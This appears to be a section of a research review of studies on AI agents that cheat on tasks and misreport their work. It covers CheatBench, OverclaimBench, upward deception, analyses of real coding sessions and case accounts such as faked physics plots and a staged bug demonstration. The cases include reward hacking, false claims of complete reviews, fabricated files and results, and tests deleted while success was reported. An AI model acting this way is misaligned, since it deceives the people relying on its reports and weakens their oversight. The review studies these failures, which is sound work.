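In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents in ten categories of work. In most categories, the agent gets an assignment it should clearly do on its own and comes across a clue to someone else's solution. Trying to read or use that solution counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but noticing the clue does not. The overall rate weights each category equally. One category, sycophancy, measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

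| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% |

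None of the categories involves training a model, and one agent's rates vary so much between categories that its overall rate is a poor guide to how it behaves in machine-learning work. The rates also depend on the harness. Muse Spark's average, excluding sycophancy, was 42% in its developer's own harness and 97% in a general one.

In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it wrote that using a colleague's submission would misrepresent its capabilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, but it opened the file in its next command.

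### When is a shortcut misconduct?

The same action can be acceptable in one task and cheating in another. Phan and colleagues note that consulting an existing proof may be what a user wants, but not if the task assesses independent work. In their chess task, changing one sentence of the prompt sharply reduced the cheating. The original sentence asked the agent to beat the best chess algorithms, while the new one asked it to show its ability against other players. Some agents given the original prompt may have thought they were allowed to use a chess program.

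*ImpossibleBench* (2025) raises a similar doubt. Its coding tasks contain tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating them. GPT-5 passed this way in 54% of cases on one version of the benchmark. Phan and colleagues point out that an agent may repair the contradictory tests and say so, which is not really cheating.

BaitBench has this ambiguity only under the standard prompt, which forbids using the test labels but does not mention overlapping sources. Looking up a source's earlier values uses only training data, so it breaks no stated rule, and it can even be the right method. If the company's classifier learns that a certain customer usually writes about urgent problems, this will help as long as that customer keeps writing. The same score would be misleading if the company planned to use the classifier for new customers. A permitted shortcut like this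 is a modelling choice, and becomes misleading when the report presents the score as valid for cases where the shortcut doesn't work.

The added rule clearly forbade taking a shortcut, but the final model still relied on one in 54% of runs. Specific wording may work better in some cases. In another preliminary test, Prasad and colleagues had agents fine-tune small language models for a benchmark. None of four runs cheated when the prompt listed forbidden actions such as training on the test data, but four of five did without those rules. In *Every Model Cheats*, the most severe of three prompts reduced GPT-5.4's cheating from 57% of tasks to 9%. Gemini 3 Flash's cheating rose from 30% to 70% under a milder warning and fell to zero under the most severe one. These figures are uncertain because each prompt covered only 23 tasks, but they show that a warning's effect can depend heavily on the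 model and the wording.

### Do agents that take shortcuts also report falsely?

In BaitBench, agents often described the shortcut openly. Both judges found reward hacking in 681 runs, and another language model examined what the agents had written in those runs.

| What the agent wrote | Share of the 681 runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method | 42.7% |
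| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Discussed only overfitting or generalisation in general terms | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness, or wrote nothing usable | 7.6% |

A report in the first group may describe the method and the public score accurately, but it misleads by presenting that score as a success. An expert could probably spot the problem from the description. Such a report therefore differs from one that describes an experiment that never took place.

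The added rule changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. Prasad and colleagues compared matching runs in which the agent used a shortcut both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share of runs in which the agent questioned the method's validity in writing rose from 10% to 27%, but these agents still submitted the solution.

Another rough test is to compare results across benchmarks for the five agents included in both CheatBench and *Into the Unknown*. The CheatBench averages here leave out sycophancy.

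| Agent | Cheating rate in CheatBench | Integrity items passed in *Into the Unknown* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 65% |

The agent that cheated least had a good integrity record, and the two that cheated most had poor ones. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra cheated about equally often, and their integrity scores are 38 points apart. Astra judged its own papers, which may have raised its score somewhat. Overall, an agent's willingness to take shortcuts seems to be a weak guide to whether its report will match its records. The comparison covers only five agents and different tasks, so it can't rule out a stronger link within individual runs.

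## Does the final report describe what the agent did?

An agent's final report describes its work as well as its results. The agent may write, for example, that it read every file or checked every run, and the reader relies on these statements to decide what still to check. Smyth and colleagues tested such statements with OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent reviews a large collection of files and writes a one-page brief.

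### Five reviews the agents could have completed

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full payment-card numbers |
| Review of a company's infrastructure code | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch operation checks permission only for the first account |
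| Sign-off on mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains a wrong step |
| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success but has failed for weeks |

All the tools worked, and the files for each task fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of all eight proprietary models in the test. These models ran in their developers' own harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. The prompts applied no pressure and asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

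Before the runs, the researchers listed the lines an agent would have to see to recognise each defect. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it did not report the defect after they removed it.

To measure coverage, a program searched the transcript for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if the agent or one of its subagents saw at least one of these lines. This rule is lenient, since an agent that saw one line of each proof and claimed to have read all 240 in full would not count as overclaiming. Agents touched every file in 32% of runs but saw every line in only 19%.

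Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the reports from runs with untouched files, eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed for 91% of these runs. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or just failed to mention the gap.

### False claims and silence

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). A targeted search can be a sensible way to prepare a one-page brief, and Smyth and colleagues accept it as legitimate. But the agents disclosed that their review was incomplete in only 152 of those runs (19.6%). In 409 (52.8%) they falsely claimed a complete review, and in 213 (27.5%) they did not disclose that it was incomplete. The researchers call both kinds of report misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs.

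| Agent | Runs with untouched files | Claimed a complete review | Silent about the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
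| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The last three columns give shares of the runs with untouched files.

When a review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 either admitted the gap or made a false claim, while Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly didn't mention it. About three quarters of Grok's incomplete reviews were misleading, although counting only explicit false claims would make it look like the most honest agent by far.

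Some of the false claims were specific. Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 left 46 of the payments service's 221 modules untouched and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample".

A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true. But compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and Terra had seen nothing of 85 of them. A reader would probably assume it had looked at them all. The prompts asked how the agent had scoped its review, so it is hard to excuse the omission as an irrelevant detail.

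An agent could skip most of the work and still report honestly on what it had done. In one run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 listed the 74 it had read line by line and called a group of 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material claimed complete coverage about as often as those that had seen nearly all of it.

### Which defects did the reports leave out?

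| Type of run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Silent about the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). The false claim did not cause the misses; agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had seen and only 2% of the others. The mix of tasks may also explain some of the difference, because the figures combine defects that are easy and hard to notice.

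Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. Readers of the other reports had no such warning. Of the 1,702 missed defects, 993 (58%) were missed in reviews with misleading reports.

### Giving the reading to subagents

Dividing the work might help if agents skip files because reading them is tedious. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, telling the agent either to use subagents for substantial parts of the review or to do everything itself.

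| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines seen, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with untouched files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation clearly improved the reviews. It also made misleading reports less common overall, but only because fewer reviews were incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, with 45 misleading reports when it worked alone and 48 when it delegated.

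When a review did remain incomplete, however, the agent almost never admitted it, and the number of admissions fell from 66 to 12. Explicit false claims also became less frequent among incomplete reviews (from 60.5% to 50.3%), so the rise in misleading reports came entirely from cases where the agent said nothing about whether the review was complete.

One possible reason is that the main agent didn't know about the gap. It may see only a subagent's summary, whereas the researchers' program also examined the subagent's own file reads. Anthropic acknowledges, as Smyth and colleagues note, that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The comparison is also between different reviews, and the 195 that stayed incomplete may have had smaller or less visible gaps than the 342.

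The agents in this experiment had instructions only to coordinate the work and combine the findings, unlike the main agents in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies, which also had to double-check their subagents' work. A similar instruction might have improved the reports in this experiment.

### When the task is impossible

OverclaimBench measures how agents report work that they could have done. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead built 200 tasks that nobody could complete as requested, because each had an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file. They gave the tasks to agents running on 11 models from 2025 or earlier. Because the tasks were impossible, the researchers only needed to check whether an agent mentioned the obstacle, not how much work it had done.

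| Obstacle | What counted as a false report | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | The agent answers without mentioning this | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | The agent answers as if it did | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is available | The agent uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
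| There is no tool for downloading the file | The agent doesn't mention the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | The agent doesn't mention this | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the two download tasks, agents also invented the missing file in 22% and 45% of cases, on average. Some saved a made-up medical record or policy report under the requested name, then analysed it as if it were genuine. A file did not count as fabricated if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic, which is why GPT-5's rate was zero when the file did not exist. But when the download tool was missing, GPT-5 did not mention the problem in 72.5% of cases.

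Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their managers. Their definition covers any case where the report suggests success but the record of the run shows failure, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. These are therefore false reports in the sense used for the support-message task.

The wording of the request had a large effect on the three models examined further. When the request no longer required a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, the share of answers that hid the failure fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. A fixed format may leave no obvious place to report a problem. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered the rate of false reports from 64–83% to 25–50%.

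These experiments isolate the agent's response to an obstacle, but they can't show how often a user will receive a false report, because that also depends on how often tools break and files go missing in normal work.

### Comparing the claim with the end state

A third approach is to check whether the task succeeded, regardless of how the agent worked. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 transcripts from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. At the end of each run, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. Advani called the result a false success if the agent announced success but the database did not match.

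False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, about 48% in retail and 3% in telecom. Most runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes were 36% of all failures but 6% of all runs. Because the 45% is a share of failures, it is not comparable with the 55% of OverclaimBench runs that ended in a misleading report.

In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also check the system's state. This may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But telecom was the only such domain, with 15 false successes, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

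Advani found a much higher rate of false success, 75.8% of failures, in AppWorld, where agents write code to handle email, payments and other personal apps. The figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. It covers only runs in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure, and it excludes two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. In a typical false success, the agent looked up information, changed nothing and declared the task done.

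Checking the end state catches errors that comparing the agent's report with the transcript would miss, but it mixes two kinds of failure. Suppose an airline agent cancels a booking as promised but miscalculates the refund, then says it has processed both. Its account of its actions is accurate, but the final state is wrong. Advani's method for the customer-service runs would label this a false success, because it looks for phrases like "successfully" in the closing message of a failed run. Under the distinction made earlier in this report, some of these false successes are undetected mistakes.

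Advani also tested whether a language model could spot false successes by reading the customer-service transcripts. The best of five judges reached an AUC of only 0.64, even though some judges had the full task specification. Advani attributes the judges' poor performance largely to the agents' confident closing language.

### Did the agents know that their reports were false?

The OverclaimBench definition deliberately does not depend on what the model believed. An agent working alone had a record of the files it had opened in its context, so it had the information it needed to write an accurate report, but it may not have used it. OverclaimBench did not question the agents afterwards, to keep the tasks natural, so these runs provide no separate evidence of what the models believed.

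Guo and colleagues' transcripts contain stronger hints. In one, an agent searched for a drug's dose, and its own program printed "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This is hard to attribute to a missing record, though it could still be a learned habit of completing the answer.

Other false claims look more like a failure to check. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, some of its reports restated the wrong step correctly and approved the proof. These reports also said that every step was justified, although the faulty step had no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. In Advani's customer-service data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success. It tended to reason about why an action should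 have worked without verifying that it had.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studied agents that move around and interact with objects, describes the same ambiguity. An agent that declares success before making any progress may have misjudged the situation or may be using the declaration as its default way to stop, and its behaviour is the same in both cases.

### From file review to machine learning

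Some machine-learning work is almost identical to these file reviews. Suppose a company's new classifier gets 240 of the 1,000 test messages wrong, and the agent is asked to read all 240 and look for patterns. The agent could read only 40 and then describe "the main causes of the 240 errors". If staff had mislabelled a group of messages among the other 200, the report would almost certainly not mention it.

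For experiments, the nearest equivalent is a skipped evaluation or an unread log. The agent might plan to test a model on 12 datasets, finish ten, and report the average as if it covered all 12. Or it might launch ten training runs, confirm that ten result files exist, and never open the log containing a warning that one run had become unstable. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, found that agents often check that a file exists or a command succeeded without looking at the contents.

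A skipped evaluation is easier to detect than an unread file, because it usually leaves a gap in the results that a program can find, while an unread file leaves no trace outside the transcript. However, the program has to work from the original plan, which Claude Fable 5's check in *Into the Unknown* did not.

The other difference is that a script can average ten scores without the agent reading the ten logs. The agent's claim to have averaged them would be true, but OverclaimBench's measure would count the logs as untouched. A fair test for machine learning would have to check claims of running something against a record of the command, and claims of inspecting something against the contents the agent saw.

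Overclaiming does occur in machine-learning and other scientific work. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in about half of the papers they examined. Yang and colleagues found that overstated success was the most common kind of unfaithful claim in recorded coding sessions. But the OverclaimBench rates should not be applied directly to such work. Smyth and colleagues made their collections large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. A project with three logs is much easier to review than a backlog of 519 documents, but reviewing a search over 500 training runs may be just as tedious.

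The ranking of agents doesn't carry over either, at least for the four models that appear in both OverclaimBench and *Into the Unknown*.

| Agent | Misleading reports, share of all OverclaimBench runs | Integrity items passed in *Into the Unknown* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 39% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 89% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's papers matched its logs and code most often, but it was the worst at disclosing which files it had skipped. Differences in harness and grading may explain part of this, and four models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the fact that Sol's reported numbers are usually accurate is no reason to assume that it read everything it was asked to review.

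## How common are false reports in real coding sessions?

To measure how often false reports reach developers in practice, researchers need recordings of sessions that developers started for their own purposes, not benchmark tasks. Studies of such recordings have found rates of 37%, 23% and 1.8%, but each rate measures something different.

### The SWE-chat collection

Most of this evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. Developers join by installing Entire.io, an open-source tool that records their sessions, including prompts, replies, commands and file edits. The tool stores these records next to the project's code, and the researchers gather them from public projects. The first release, in April 2026, covered nearly 6,000 sessions from 205 projects. By September it had grown to almost 18,000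 sessions from 589 users in 707 projects.

These users are early adopters of a new tool who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Claude Code accounts for 69% of sessions, down from 85% in the first release. The dataset has no company code. It also lacks many failures, because the tool doesn't publish a session if the developer abandons everything the agent produced.

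The most common specific request is to explain existing code (18% of prompts), followed by version control (13%), writing new code (12%) and debugging (12%). A language model labelled about 46% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions as correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

### A random sample of reports

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where possible, which left 435 reports of actual work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They did not label a claim unfaithful just because a test was missing.

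Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two contained exactly one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

The rate for individual claims is lower. The accuracy figures Yang and colleagues give for an automatic detector imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each. If the unfaithful claims were scattered at random over reports of equal length, about 73% of reports would contain at least one. The actual share is half that, so unfaithful claims tend to occur together. A reader who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the report.

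The 37% includes small errors. In one report, the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users had to press a button to load more entries. The researchers did not count claims as unfaithful if the records could neither confirm nor refute them. They also examined only one report per session, and a long session can contain many, so the share of sessions with at least one unfaithful claim is probably higher than 37%.

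### Problems that developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and 14,789 from users of SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, mostly from code editors. The study counted only problems that a developer noticed and complained about.

GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, it discarded episodes that the quoted conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896 candidates. Two annotators checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. More than a third of the discarded candidates were claims that an agent had not done something, when it could have done it outside the recorded log. A missing log entry is therefore weak evidence of a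 false claim unless the log is known to be complete.

The agent misreported the status of its work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes. Only violating an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%) were more common. An episode can belong to several categories.

In one case, a developer asked the agent to check, item by item, that a task was finished and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

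The 22.58% is a share of problems, so it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, they would affect 18% of the 20,574 sessions.

### Severe cases

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and her colleagues at Transluce, which makes software for analysing agents' behaviour, looked for a narrower set of cases. They had a language model grade sessions for "overselling", meaning false, misleading or overconfident statements about the work, including declaring an unfinished task done or concealing an error. The model marked a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

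The judge found severe overselling in about 86 of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (1.8%) and in a few of the 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff (0.1%).

In one example of overselling, an agent had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted a failing test that it had not managed to convert and mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but its summary for the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick.

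The gap between the two groups is probably too large to be due to chance. But the groups differ in users, tasks and perhaps models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. Neither percentage includes milder overselling.

### Why the three rates do not conflict

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any unfaithful claim, however small | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% |
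| Tang and colleagues | Problems in which the agent misreported its work | 16,118 problems that developers objected to | 22.58% |
| Zhang | Sessions with severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

If someone picked one report from each of 1,000 sessions, about 372 of the reports would contain an unfaithful claim. Developers would raise about 783 problems in those sessions, and about 177 of the problems would concern a misreported status. Severe overselling would occur in about 18 of the sessions.

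All three can be true, because many unfaithful claims are minor and developers don't object to all of them. The gap between 372 and 177 suggests that more than half of the reports with an unfaithful claim draw no objection. This estimate is rough because most of Tang and colleagues' sessions come from outside SWE-chat. A developer may also notice an error and fix it without comment.

### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

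To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 297 cases with 339 claims they could classify, a few of which fit two categories.

| Category | Claims | What the agent reported | What the records showed |
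|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | A rebuilt plugin "should start normally" | The agent had tested it only with a stand-in for the real program, and it hung when the user tried it |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14 | The agent had added four tasks to the original six, which makes ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A particular component carried no audio and caused the silence | This was one possible cause, and no test had isolated it |
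| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The new version was "deployed and healthy" | The health check had covered an older version, and the new one had not started |

In 110 of the claims that overstated success, part of the promised work was missing. One agent updated a form and said all changes were in place, but it had not touched a second set of controls on the same page. In 71, the promised behaviour failed under some condition. For example, an agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the interface still requested only 100. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole feature worked, as with the plugin.

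Misattributed evidence most resembles the wrong-source numbers in *Into the Unknown*, because in both the evidence is real but belongs to something else. It is much less prominent in these coding sessions, probably because they mostly concern whether software works and seldom involve reporting measurements.

The 69.3% is probably higher than the share of all unfaithful claims that overstate success, because the cases were selected through a challenge and an admission. A user who tries a feature soon discovers that it doesn't work, but a false account of a check, or a wrong explanation of a bug that has since disappeared, is much easier to miss. The 37% does not have this problem, because the researchers selected those reports without regard to whether anyone had complained.

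### The database repair, step by step

In Yang and colleagues' case of the missing database tables, the agent added calls to a setup routine that discarded every command without producing an error.

1. The routine splits the setup instructions, written in the database language SQL, into chunks. It discards any chunk that begins with a comment, which is a note for human readers.
2. Every chunk begins with a comment. A typical one might have a first line explaining what the table is for, followed by the command that creates it. The rule was probably meant to skip chunks with nothing but a comment in them, but it also discards the commands.
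3. No commands are left to run, so the routine creates no tables. Nothing can fail either, so there is no error at this point.
4. The original errors return when the user restarts the server. Only after the user objects does the agent re-examine the routine and find the fault.

The report would have been accurate if the agent had written only that it had added calls to the setup routine. The agent could have checked that the tables would exist by restarting the server and listing them.

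The same thing could happen with the support-message classifier. Suppose the agent adds a step to remove duplicate messages, but the step also compares arrival times, so no two messages match and it removes nothing. The code runs without an error, and the agent reports that duplicates no longer inflate the test score. The only sign of the mistake would be an unchanged row count, whereas in the database case a visible error exposed the mistake within minutes.

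### After a user objects

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 of the admitted cases from the disputed report to the last activity that dealt with the problem.

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

A few long cases raise the averages, so the medians describe a typical case better. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and the tools it ran. It excludes the time between the agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user may be reading or testing, so it does not measure human effort.

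It also includes some work that would have been necessary even without the false statement. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the result to the wrong repository. The user noticed that the original request still showed conflicts. The agent then needed several attempts to find out where the changes had gone and where they should go. An accurate report would have saved the user from having to discover the problem, but the agent would still have had to deliver the changes.

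Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Excluding the initial objections, the figure was still 31%. Software that keeps failing annoys users even when the agent reports the failures honestly, so the false reports can't account for the entire difference.

Agents rarely corrected problems unprompted. Tang and colleagues could see how the problem was resolved in 1,504 of their episodes, which cover all kinds of problems. The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of these episodes and unprompted in 3%. In the rest, the developer took over.

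### How much do reports leave out?

A report with no false claims can still leave out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured what share of an agent's actions its final message mentions. They used the first release of SWE-chat, had a language model extract the claims from each message, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

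Reports cover a small share of the agent's actions mainly because they are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 7% of a session that long. Even a statement that the agent updated seven files would count as one action. A summary that listed all 59 actions would be of little use to most readers, so low coverage is not evidence of dishonesty. Coverage was also only 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code than in other sessions.

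Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but this part of their method failed validation. When simple matching rules could not settle a claim, they used a language model to judge whether the log supported it. They checked 99 of these judgments against hand coding. The model classified 66 of the claims as supported, and the hand coding classified 36 as supported. The two agreed on 55 claims (55.6%).

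Much of that agreement could be chance. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on

0.667 × 0.364 + 0.333 × 0.636 = 0.455

of the claims. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that is possible:

*κ* = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.185 is very poor. The model was too lenient. It accepted 37 claims that failed the hand coding and rejected only seven that passed. One claim that failed the hand coding was that all tests had passed, although the log showed only file reads and searches, with no test run.

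Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the judge model's overall result that 35.3% of claims lacked support. This figure is close to Yang and colleagues' 37% but doesn't confirm it, because the 35.3% is a share of claims and comes from a judge that failed its test.

The same model helped to match claims with actions, so its leniency could also affect the one-in-eleven figure. The researchers argue that leniency can only add matches, so the true share would be even lower. However, each claim could be matched to only one action, which lowers the measured share. The figure is best taken as a rough sign that the reports are brief.

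They also found that when an agent departed from its plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. This could mean that agents sometimes report what they intended to do. But the researchers used the same log to calculate both the departure and the resemblance, so part of the relationship may result from the calculation itself.

### Shared data and ordinary software

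All four studies use SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their admitted cases from Tang and colleagues' labels, so the four results are not independent. Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated, so the rates mostly describe one developer's models in early 2026. Only the SpecStory sessions and Transluce's own sessions add separate data, and severe overselling was far less common in Transluce's sessions than in SWE-chat.

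None of these rates is specific to machine-learning work. Baumann and colleagues found that most of the projects in SWE-chat are applications for end users or tools for developers. People often notice faults in such software when they use it, as happened with the missing database column. But a classifier whose test data leaked into its training set runs normally and gets a good score. Users would therefore object to fewer false reports about experiments, and a study that relied on objections or admissions would miss more of them. The 37% depends less on what users notice, because Yang and colleagues compared the reports with the records. It is unknown whether the rate would be similar for reports on experiments, since these contain more measurements and fewer claims that a user can test by opening the program.

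## What happens when an error comes to light later?

In recorded coding sessions, users typically needed three more messages to settle a disputed report. Some errors cause far more trouble, and the best evidence about them comes from detailed accounts of single projects, which show how an error arose, how someone noticed it and what the agent said afterwards.

### A physics paper with an altered plot

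In *Vibe physics*, which Anthropic published, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in December 2025. The task was to predict the shape of the debris from particle collisions near a point where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions and never edited its files.

After three days Claude had a 20-page draft with professional-looking plots, and according to Schwartz it told him the draft was perfect. When he read it, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. He had Claude fix these faults and kept asking it to check again until it found nothing more. Claude then drew a plot with a band that was supposed to show three kinds of uncertainty. Schwartz discovered that it had dropped one because it seemed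 too large, and had adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The most serious error was in the formula the whole paper depended on, which Claude had copied from a different physical system. Schwartz didn't notice this at first either.

When he challenged one suspicious term, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". Another time it wrote "I cheated!" and explained that its code multiplied one part of the answer by a correction factor. The full and partial results therefore agreed whenever the factor was 1, whether or not the physics was right.

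Schwartz reports in an appendix that the project took 270 sessions, 110 drafts and 50–60 hours of human oversight. Getting the results right took about a week. He estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, so the checking was well worth the time. He also writes that Claude faked results hoping he wouldn't notice. The altered plot is good evidence of the faking, but not of that motive.

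### A staged demonstration

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI's agent Codex fabricated the proof he had asked for. He wanted Codex to find which change had introduced a bug in a program's interface. Codex named several changes that could not have caused the bug, then a plausible-looking one that it claimed to have confirmed with a test.

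Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex replied that it lacked permission, which Luu says was false, and offered a video from a simpler setup instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu still had doubts, so he repeated the test by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment in which the bug would appear. He doesn't report what Codex said when he found out, or how much time he lost.

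If a machine-learning agent produced a convincing graph of a training run that never happened, checking it by hand might mean training the model again.

### An error that a colleague noticed

The astrophysicist Paul Sutter had no doubts about his agents' work until he presented it. In Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026), he describes having coding agents rewrite VIDE, his program for finding the vast empty regions between galaxies. The new version ran ten times faster and could handle surveys a hundred times larger. It also seemed much better at the edges of a survey, where the data stop. The agents drew the plots and drafted the commentary, and their answers showed no hesitation when he checked their reasoning.

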